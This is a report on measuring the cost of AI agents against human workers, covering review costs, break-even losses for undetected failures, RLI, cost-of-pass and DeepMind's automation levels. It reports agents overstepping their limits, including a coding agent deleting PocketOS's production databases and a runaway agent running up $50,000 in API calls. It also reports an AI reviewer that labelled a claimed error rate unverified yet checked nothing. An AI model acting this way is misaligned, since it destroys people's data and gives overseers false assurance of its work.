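If a person approves every step, a level test should include the cost of all the time that person is occupied, including waits between decisions that are too short for other work. It should also count the time the agent is idle because the person is away. Chatrath and colleagues point out that an intervention changes what the agent does next, so evaluators can't estimate its effect from saved runs. They have to run the agent with a real or simulated person, which makes agents with little autonomy more expensive to test.

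When a person approves only the result, the test should include the cost of reading it, repairing it and redoing any work from scratch. If the person does other work while the agent runs or the result waits for review, that time counts only towards elapsed time.

If reviewers check only a sample, the total is the time spent reviewing and repairing that sample plus the expected time lost to failures in the rest. Random sampling rarely gives the lowest total. In the example, full review takes 54 minutes per job and no review lets through one failure in every five jobs, so the totals are equal if each failure takes up 270 minutes of somebody's time. Checking every job saves time if a failure takes longer than that, and checking none saves time if it takes less. Random checks are useful mainly because they show how often the agent fails.

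Choosing which results to check can save time overall. If reviewers can find half of all failures by reading the fifth of results with the agent's lowest confidence scores, review and repairs take 18 minutes per job and 10% of jobs still go wrong. This approach takes the least total time when each missed failure adds between 180 and 360 minutes.

If nobody reviews the work, the test should count the losses from every failure and the cost of showing that review is unnecessary. According to Lijo, to show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below p, someone has to check about 3/p results and find no errors. That means about 60 results for 5% and 300 for 1%. At GDPval's 109 minutes and $86 per review, 300 checks take 545 hours and cost $25,800. Spread over 10,000 jobs, this is $2.58 each, but over 500 jobs it is about $52 each, far more than the cost of a run.

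Unnecessary review also adds cost and time. In an experiment on short financial briefs, Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 write drafts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 check them. Sonnet 5.5 checked every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet 5.5 write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long.

The evidence for skipping review also goes out of date. Chatrath and colleagues would repeat their whole test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. An organisation that switches models every few months would have to pay for the 300 checks each time and spread the cost over only a few months of jobs.

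## The cost of failures that nobody catches

The savings calculated from GDPval's data assume that a reviewer catches every bad draft. A full comparison would also include the cost of the errors that reviewers miss.

### The break-even loss

People also make serious mistakes that nobody catches in time, so a fair comparison charges the agent only for the extra ones. The excess failure rate is the share of the agent workflow's results that contain an undetected failure, minus the same share for people working without the agent. The saving is then:

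net saving per task = human cost − cost of the agent workflow − (excess failure rate × average loss per failure)

Setting the net saving to zero gives the largest loss per failure at which the agent still pays for itself:

break-even loss = (human cost − cost of the agent workflow) ÷ excess failure rate

In the one-try calculation for GPT-5.2, the agent workflow cost $195 per task and the expert cost $361. That is a saving of $166 before counting the cost of undetected failures.

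| Excess failure rate | The agent pays only if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $166,000 |
| 0.5% | $33,200 |
| 1% | $16,600 |
| 3% | $5,500 |
| 10% | $1,660 |

An organisation can use this figure without knowing exactly what a failure costs. A marketing team whose worst mistake means reprinting a $2,000 brochure could accept an excess rate of 3%, but a tax adviser who risks a $50,000 penalty on each mistake could not accept 1%. Lijo calculates the same quantity in minutes of working time and borrows the idea from health economics, where researchers divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings.

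The excess rate can also be negative if the agent workflow lets through fewer errors than people do. An agent that costs $30 more per report but prevents one undetected error in every hundred reports is worth using if an error costs more than $3,000.

The formula assumes that an agent's failures cost as much on average as a person's. If they don't, it needs a separate failure rate and average loss for each.

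Small test sets can't measure excess rates of this size. If 1% of a model's results contained an undetected failure, there would still be an 11% chance that GDPval's 220 graded tasks included none. Distinguishing a 2% rate for the agent from a 1% rate for people takes about 2,300 audited results from each, at the usual statistical standards. Lijo recommends that auditors examine finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it.

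### Severity ratings in GDPval

The only severity data from GDPval are the ratings that Patwardhan and colleagues collected for GPT-5's losing drafts. Raters judged about 3% of these drafts "catastrophic" and about 29% either "bad" or "catastrophic". A "bad" draft was unfit for use but not dangerous.

GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its drafts were catastrophic and about 18% were either bad or catastrophic. None of the published savings include the losses these drafts would cause.

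If nobody reviewed GPT-5's drafts, each would save about $360. Assuming that professionals never make catastrophic mistakes, the break-even loss for a catastrophic draft would be about $20,000. If the expert reviews each draft and catches 90% of the catastrophic ones, the rate of undetected catastrophic drafts falls to 0.18%. Because review also cuts the saving to $54 per task, the break-even loss rises only to about $30,000.

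The 1.8% is uncertain because nobody rated the severity of errors in the drafts that won, and one of those drafts could have contained a dangerous mistake that the graders missed. Nobody rated the professionals' deliverables on the same scale either, so the human rate and the model's excess over it are unknown. Later models win more often, but a win rate doesn't measure how bad the remaining losses are.

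### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) provides both the human error rate and the time saved on a task designed to lie outside the abilities of GPT-4. The researchers recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and gave the task to 373 of them. These consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. A consultant who pasted everything into GPT-4 would probably get the wrong brand.

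One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after an introduction to writing prompts. Lijo calculated the break-even loss from the results.

| Group | Average time | Wrong answers | Break-even loss per extra wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 15.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 29.4% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 with introduction | 26.2 minutes | 40.0% | 47 minutes |

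GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this task only if someone could find and undo each extra wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without AI. At $100 an hour, 48 minutes of work costs $80, and a company that invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than that.

The human error rate matters because nearly one consultant in six was wrong without AI. An evaluator who assumed that people never err would count the third group's full 40% error rate against it and get a break-even loss of 29 minutes instead of 47.

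The consultants who used GPT-4 also wrote more convincing reports. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. The average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with both GPT-4 and the introduction. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. A manager who judges a report by how well it argues would therefore be more likely to approve a wrong one if the consultant used AI.

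Despite the 2026 date, this evidence comes from consultants who used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes that the working paper appeared that September. Current models would probably do much better on this task.

Newer work suggests that the same kind of error persists on other tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review published in July, concludes that models have passed documented expert baselines on many well-specified tasks, but that people are still ahead on reliability over long tasks and on calibration, meaning how well someone's confidence matches how often they are right. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI products on 60 legal cases and counted wrong answers given with high confidence. ChatGPT gave four (6.7%), Perplexity nine (15%) and Meta AI 19 (31.7%).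 These errors are the hardest for a reviewer to catch because nothing in the answer signals a problem. The test had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the products make these errors more often than people do.

The same researchers surveyed 380 students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented case citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. People may start checking after an AI has misled them. But students who rarely check would also be less likely to notice a fake citation, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

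### How much checking is worth doing

Lijo's model of checking, which draws on the mathematics of searching for hidden objects, predicts how many errors a careful worker will let through. It needs four quantities:

- q is the chance that a draft contains an error.
- k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- r is the time it takes to repair an error.
- c is the time somebody loses later if the worker misses the error.

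The chance of finding an error within V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/k), so each additional minute is less useful than the last. Another minute is worth spending as long as the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error, multiplied by (c − r) ÷ k, is more than 1. The worker should therefore stop when that chance has fallen to:

threshold = k ÷ (c − r)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking stops saving time once the chance that an error remains falls to a threshold of 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. The best checking time is k × ln(q ÷ threshold), where k is the average time to find an error and q is the share of drafts that contain one. If q is already below the threshold, the best checking time is zero.

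| Drafts with an error | Time spent checking | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

At first, a better AI model makes the work faster but not more accurate. Cutting the error rate in its drafts from 10% to 1% saves the worker 11.5 minutes per task, but the client receives just as many errors because the worker checks less. Accuracy improves only once the drafts are good enough that checking them is no longer worth the worker's time.

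Making the work easier to check improves quality sooner. If a link beside each figure halved the time it takes to find an error, the threshold would drop to 0.42% and half as many errors would get through.

The worker also has to know the model's error rate. Suppose 30% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes only 3% do. The worker checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of the finished work contains an error instead of 0.85%. Including the time not spent on repairs, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task. Once the missed errors come to light, the total is 33.5 minutes worse. A worker who instead believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes to unnecessary checking.

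A level test that measured only working time would rate the over-trusting worker as more productive. The consultants' results fit this pattern, but Lijo points out that they also fit a worker who judged GPT-4 correctly and checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment carries no penalty.

Some of these predictions depend on simplifying assumptions. If the worker stops at the first error instead of reading the whole draft, the share of errors that gets through is no longer constant. It rises from 0.60% when 30% of drafts have an error to 0.84% when 2% do, so workers miss a slightly larger share with better AI models. Under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, checking time no longer follows the formula. In all these cases, over-trust still never makes the work slower or cleaner. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on people.

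### When it is safe to stop checking

According to the model, a worker can stop checking when the error rate falls below the threshold. The number of clean checks needed to show that it has comes from the chance that n drafts in a row contain no errors, which is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance can be no more than 5%:

n = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

For the 0.85% threshold, this means auditing 352 drafts without finding an error. If the auditor finds one error, the number needed rises to about 560 drafts.

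The number of clean drafts needed also rises with the stakes. If a missed error wastes 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls to 0.083% and the auditor needs about 3,600 clean drafts. A firm that writes 500 briefs a year would take more than seven years to collect them, and would probably switch models long before then. For low-volume, high-stakes work, checking every result takes less time than proving that checks are unnecessary.

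### An experiment with an AI reviewer

Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 found nothing to correct in 20 drafts, also included drafts with one planted error each. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. The reviewer could look up one line of a report at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

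When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer's lookups mostly followed this arithmetic. At a 2% error rate, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, 54% of reviews covered every line, and at 10% or more, all of them did. Overall, 96% of the reviews made either no lookups or all nine, whereas the model of checking predicts a gradual increase in lookups as the error rate rises.

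Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of them, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Under the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes for missed errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

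The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. An organisation that uses one model to check another should therefore measure the drafter's error rate itself. It can also require the reviewer to make a minimum number of checks, whatever the reviewer concludes.

The experiment covered one reviewer model, one kind of document and 540 short sessions. The errors were planted and may be easier to find than natural ones. Lijo had no natural errors to test because Claude Haiku 5.5 made no mistakes in its 140 briefs. If each brief counts as an independent test, Haiku's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is under the 4.5% break-even rate, so the organisation in this example could have skipped review.

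### Losses in 2026

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company's agent was reconciling accounts when it could not process a corrupted empty value and kept retrying. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. At a saving of $166 per task, one such failure in about every 300 tasks would cancel the whole benefit. A spending limit that stopped the agent would have reduced the loss to that limit.

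Other losses are harder to price. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the backups were lost too, and that the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with more permissions than it needed. Reviewing the finished work could not have prevented the loss, because the damage happened during the run.

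Some of these failures happened because people gave an agent wrong instructions. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* cites two examples from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. One retailer's agent sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours because of a mistake in its instructions. At an electronics company, a flagship device was listed at an 85% discount for three hours because of a similar mistake, and more than 700 customers ordered it. If the device normally cost $500 and the company honoured every order, it gave up about $300,000. The executive did not name either company.

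A person could have made the same mistake about refunds, but someone writing emails by hand might have sent a hundred in six hours instead of 18,000. Agents can repeat an error many times before anyone notices it. A level test that uses the same loss per failure for agents and people could therefore underestimate the agent's costs even if its failure rates are correct.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary of the research, Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies, and 137 involved actual damage, including 65 deletions of data. The counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in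 that period or how many failures companies kept quiet. Cyera estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. Cyera sells products for controlling such risks, but the estimate is plausible, since agents rarely need to delete a database and approving a deletion takes seconds.

### What insurers charge

A cost comparison could use the premium for insuring against an agent's mistakes in place of the estimated loss. To set that premium, an insurer would have to estimate how often the mistakes happen and how much they cost, then add its own expenses and a margin for unusually bad years. Insurers have so far published little about what they charge for this coverage.

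Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million. Insurers often base such policies on simulated tests of how likely a system is to make errors. But according to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is "silent", meaning ordinary business policies neither include nor exclude it. Those policies' premiums include no separate charge for agent errors.

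National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell will sell to small and medium-sized US companies from January 2027. It can cover misdirected transactions, the cost of correcting an agent's output, and runaway usage charges like those in the accounting case. Armilla insures against "AI agent mistakes", including incorrect decisions, for up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model.

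The only available price comes from a weak source, AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* (2026), an anonymous market guide that puts the annual premium for $5 million of cover at $15,000 to $45,000. That would add $1.50 to $4.50 per task for a company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a year. If they do only 200, it would add $75 to $225 per task, or 45% to 136% of the $166 saving. The company would still bear any loss that the policy excludes, and Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million cyber policy may pay only $500,000 on a claim involving AI.

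Insurers have trouble pricing coverage for AI failures because test results don't transfer well. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, how often a model makes things up varies with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it. Insurers would normally use past claims instead, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that agents change too quickly for old claims to predict new ones. They also point out that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A defect in one provider's model could cause failures at thousands of companies at once, whereas people at different companies mostly make mistakes independently. An insurer must hold reserves for such an event, so its premium will be higher than the average loss.

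*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes, much like the net-saving formula, that automation is profitable when its expected benefit exceeds the sum of the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains with the company. Its method would price each task from the customer's exposure and a log of the agent's actions, and would send an action to a person only if the expected loss avoided is larger than the cost of review. On simulated customers, the average pricing error was $569 per task, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same price. In 1,000 real logs from coding agents, selective review and other controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The dollar amounts come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, because no insurer yet has a history of settled claims for AI agents.

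## Benchmarks that put cost into the score

GDPval's win rate measures quality alone, so Patwardhan and colleagues calculated costs separately. A few other tests put a price on each task and report results in money. One is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. Its prices come from freelance work.

### Projects and prices

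Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* by recruiting 358 freelancers on Upwork, buying samples of their past work for $41 each on average, and adding some projects from other sources. After checking and cleaning, they had 240 projects. Each has a written brief, any files the client supplied, and the deliverable a professional produced. In one project, a designer turned a scanned floor plan and site photos into bathroom designs and furniture layouts. In another, an animator made five short videos to advertise a pair of earbuds.

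The professionals reported how long the work took and what they earned for it, or estimated a fair price for doing it again. The projects are worth $143,991 in total. The mean price is $600 across all 240 projects, or $633 without the 5% that have no recorded price. The median price is $200, and the median time is 11.5 hours.

The average project took 28.9 hours, which implies pay of about $22 an hour, compared with $54 in GDPval's cost analysis. For work of the same length, an AI agent therefore has to cost less to reach parity on RLI. Some of the gap may reflect old prices, since Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for inflation.

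The choice of projects also affects the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this exclusion lowers the score. They also left out work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, which probably raises it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents and concluded that the tasks in all three are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can fully automate a profession.

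### Automation rate, dollars earned and autoflation

RLI's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators compare the two and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. If the professional's version has a small flaw, they excuse a similar one in the agent's.

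"Dollars earned" is the sum of the human prices of the projects an agent completed. At release, the best agent was Manus, which completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. If all six had a recorded price, they averaged $287, less than half the overall average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed five projects each, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

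Neither score includes what the agent cost to run. Mazeika and colleagues' third measure, "autoflation", does. It is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, does each one:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful cost of each project ÷ sum of the human prices)

If an agent fails a project, the formula treats its cost as infinite, so that agent can never be the cheapest option. If every agent fails, the lowest cost is the human price.

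Suppose a bundle has three projects and a client can use either of two agents:

| Project | Freelancer's price | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5, succeeds | $20, succeeds | $5 |
| Animation | $300 | $5, fails | $100, fails | $300 |
| Floor plan | $600 | $5, fails | $150, succeeds | $150 |

The cheapest successes add up to $455 and the freelancers' prices to $1,000, so autoflation is 54.5%. But a client could save that much only by knowing in advance which agent would succeed at what. A client who ran both agents on everything would pay $285 for the runs and $300 for a freelancer to make the animation, and save 41.5%. Somebody would also have to check the six deliverables to find the three good ones. If each check cost $20, the saving would be 29.5%.

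Autoflation therefore counts failed runs as free and leaves out the cost of checking which deliverables succeeded. It is a reasonable index of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of projects, but it overstates what a client would save.

Mazeika and colleagues say only that autoflation was close to the floor at release, but their other figures imply that it was between about 1% and 4.6%. It would be at the low end if Manus spent the $30 maximum on each of its six successes and no other agent added anything, and at the high end if no two agents succeeded on the same project and all the runs were free.

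Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard page, defines a similar measure called "cost savings". It averages one agent's percentage saving across projects, counting a failed project as 0%. Because every project has equal weight, cheap projects matter more than they do in autoflation. If an agent does a $100 project for $5 and fails a $900 one, its cost savings are 47.5%, but the bundle costs only 9.5% less.

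### From 2.5% to 21%

The best automation rate had risen to 4.2% before July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Some reports give 16.1% because evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

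In more recent results from Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first at 21.25%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. Fable 5.1 is third at 17.92%.

These gains come partly from the test set-up. In the July round, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a graphics chip if they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A critic agent inspected each deliverable and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results and helped turn extra spending into better work, but the center has not yet measured how much each extra dollar helps.

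### The cost of an accepted project

Dividing the spending limit by the automation rate gives the maximum cost of the runs per project done well enough for a client to accept. For Fable 5, that is $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, well above the average human price of $600.

| Agent | Spending limit | Automation rate | Maximum run cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | $30 | 2.5% | $1,200 |
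| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 |

These figures are upper bounds because they assume every run reached its spending limit. In the 2025 round, runs cost an average of $2.34 across all agents. At that price, Manus's runs would have cost about $94 per accepted project instead of $1,200. Fable 5 probably came closer to its limit, since the critic could trigger repeated revisions. But the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them, and it hasn't published average spending.

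Fable 5's runs would cost less than $600 per accepted project if they averaged less than $95 each. Even then, Fable 5 might not have cost parity, because the projects it completed may have been cheaper than average, as Manus's were in 2025. The limit may also exclude the graphics chip and the desktop.

The $950 leaves out the cost of review, so the total could be higher. Evaluators in 2025 took 11.4 minutes on average to compare a deliverable with the professional's. They stopped as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and many flaws were obvious, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer as the work improves. A real client would also have no professional version to compare the work with.

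The cost of failed runs and review nearly eliminates the 2025 saving. Running an agent on all 240 projects at $2.34 each costs $562. Checking each project once, at 11.4 minutes per check, takes 46 hours and costs about $1,000 at $22 an hour. Manus's successes would have replaced $1,720 of freelance work, so a client would have saved about $155, or 0.1% of the bundle's price. If review cost GDPval's $54 an hour instead, the client would have lost about $1,300.

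The same calculation for Fable 5 requires assumptions about its spending and the value of the projects it completed. If its runs averaged $75, half the limit, and its 38 completed projects were worth $600 each, the autoflation formula would give a 13.9% lower cost for the bundle. A client who paid for all 240 runs and one check of each would save 2.6%. If every run cost the full $150, the client would lose about $14,000.

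Clients could do better by sending agents only the kinds of project that agents are good at, but a project's length does not show which those are. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on RLI were flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased, whereas win rates on GDPval fell. In the 2025 round, agents did best on audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

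### Why a cheap judge is not enough

Automated review would make it far cheaper to find the successful projects. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for this purpose, an agent that opens both deliverables in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

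| Model | Human evaluators accepted | Automated judge accepted | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Even if the judge accepted every good GPT-5.5 deliverable, about 65% of what it accepted would be work that the human evaluators had rejected. An organisation that relied on the judge would send out these undetected failures, and the calculation of cost per accepted result would count them as successes.

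The judge is likely to miss some of the same faults that agents miss in their own work. For the bathroom project, for example, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and agents are still weak at using 3D software.

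The judge could still save money as a first filter. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, and it accepted only about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables. Having a person check only those 43 would save about 37 hours, at 11.4 minutes per deliverable. The saving is real only if the judge rarely rejects good work, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't report how often it does.

### Cost-of-pass

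Unlike autoflation, cost-of-pass includes the cost of failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = average cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt is correct

If an attempt costs 10 cents and is right 5% of the time, a correct answer costs $2 on average. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue of agents. If a model can never solve the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

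Erol and colleagues also treat a human expert as one of the options. They assume that a qualified expert is always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the fee. The "frontier" cost-of-pass is the lowest among all the models and the expert. If the expert charges $12, the model with a 5% success rate is the better choice at $2. If the model's success rate were 0.5%, its cost-of-pass would be $20 and the expert would be cheaper.

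The researchers tested ten models on six sets of questions, including the 2024 edition of AIME, a US school mathematics competition. An AIME problem cost $15.33 on average with Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and an expert available, and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and an expert available. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass halved every 7.1 months on AIME and every 2.6 months on MATH-500, another set of competition problems. Four of the six sets still required people because they included at least one problem that no model could solve.

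Extra attempts rarely lowered the frontier cost-of-pass. Having a model answer three or four times and taking the most common answer did not lower it on any set. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered it by 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 7% on one other set. These were question-and-answer tests with models from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't contradict the Center for AI Safety's finding that a critic helped on long projects.

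The human baseline also affects the score, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model just by hiring experts in different countries. When Erol and colleagues replaced their original hourly rates with rates for experts in India, paying a person to solve an AIME problem cost $2.84 to $4.55, and the average cost with o3-mini available fell from $2.03 to $0.49. Small, cheap models became slightly more attractive because paying a person to take over after a failure cost less.

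Cost-of-pass has the same weakness as autoflation because it also assumes that correct answers can be recognised for free. Erol and colleagues demonstrated the problem by telling Llama-3.1-8B to pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. A random answer costs almost nothing and is right about a quarter of the time, so guessing had a cost-of-pass of $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real model.

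Patwardhan and colleagues' repeated-tries formula adds the cost of checking to each attempt, which removes the guesser's advantage. The guesser needs four attempts on average, so if each check costs $1, the guesser's cost is about $4 per correct answer. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right 75% of the time costs $1.47 per correct answer.

Erol and colleagues suggest this change, along with charges for tools and for the damage wrong answers cause, but leave all three out of their main results. They also suggest counting a pass only if the model succeeds several times in a row. If four successes in a row were required, a random guesser would pass less than 0.4% of the time.

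### Spending limits and spending curves

A test can also include cost by limiting what a system may spend. The nonprofit ARC Prize did this in its 2025 contest, which gave each entry a fixed computing budget for solving visual puzzles, so no one could win by buying more. Interactive tests can limit actions instead of dollars, which avoids choosing a price for tokens. But actions are only a rough measure of cost, because an agent can generate ten words of reasoning or ten thousand between clicks.

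Scores without such limits are harder to compare. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI 3, a test of novel problem-solving. This comparison doesn't account for spending, so the gap could reflect greater ability, greater spending or both.

A spending limit can test cost parity only if it is below the human price of each task. RLI's $150 limit for Fable 5 is below the average project price, but half of the priced projects cost $200 or less. On many of those, an agent that spent the full $150 would save little or nothing.

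Companies increasingly publish cost per task alongside their models' scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on the programming test CursorBench 3.2 at half the cost per task. These figures help customers choose between models, but a level test also needs the cost of a person doing the same tasks.

METR compares agents with people across a range of budgets to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. The comparison counts all of an agent's spending, whether or not it leads to an improvement. METR also proposes a "cost saving" measure, which assumes that a laboratory uses an agent until a further dollar would achieve more if spent on a person, and then switches to people. The saving is what people would have charged for the progress the agent made, minus what the agent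 cost.

The expenditure horizon exists only while agents' progress slows faster than people's. If agents stayed ahead at every budget, the two progress curves would never cross. METR writes that if this held across the most advanced AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

In the NanoGPT experiment, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR retested their final versions. METR thinks only about 70% of even the best models' changes would meet the maintainer's standard for inclusion in the project.

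### What each test counts

The table compares the costs in these measures with those in the GDPval calculations and in agentic ROI, the formula from Liu, Qin and colleagues that uses human time with and without an agent.

| Measure | Run | Retries | Review | Redone work | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval naive ratio | yes | no | no | no | no |
| GDPval ratio with review | yes | in one version | yes | yes | no |
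| RLI automation rate and dollars earned | no | no | no | no | no |
| RLI autoflation | successful runs only | no | no | yes | no |
| Cost-of-pass | yes | yes | optional | only if the expert is cheapest | optional |
| METR's expenditure horizon | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| Agentic ROI | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Autoflation counts redone work because a project that every agent fails stays in the bundle at the freelancer's full price. METR's entry for undetected failures is "partly" because retesting removes false gains from the result, but METR doesn't estimate what relying on those gains would have cost a laboratory.

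No measure in the table accounts for undetected failures by default. RLI comes closest to measuring how often they would occur, since its human evaluators catch bad work that an automated judge accepts, but its formulas don't assign a loss to that work. The GDPval ratio with review covers the costs of a single task most completely, while RLI has more realistic projects and prices. Combining them would require RLI's average run costs and the time a client takes to review a deliverable without a professional version to compare it with.

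Of these measures, only the GDPval ratios and agentic ROI include time. RLI records how long the professionals worked, but an agent that finishes in ten minutes gets the same score as one that uses all 24 hours. An agent could therefore do well on autoflation without reaching time parity, particularly on a project that a freelancer could finish in an afternoon.

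## Which published levels mention cost or speed

The wording of a published level determines what a tester has to measure. Most levels set a standard for the quality of the work but not for its cost. A few mention cost, usually in a single clause, without explaining how to calculate it.

### Google DeepMind's automation level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) lists "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Two of these levels concern machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building better AI.

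- **ML R&D automation level 1.** A model can fully automate the work of any Google team of researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".
- **ML R&D acceleration level 1.** Google has used a model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. This level has no cost clause.

The automation level depends on what a model can do, so a tester could in principle check it by giving agents a team's work and comparing their results and costs with the team's. The acceleration level describes what has already happened at the company. If Google ran agents that cost ten times as much as its researchers and progress doubled, it could reach the acceleration level without reaching the automation level.

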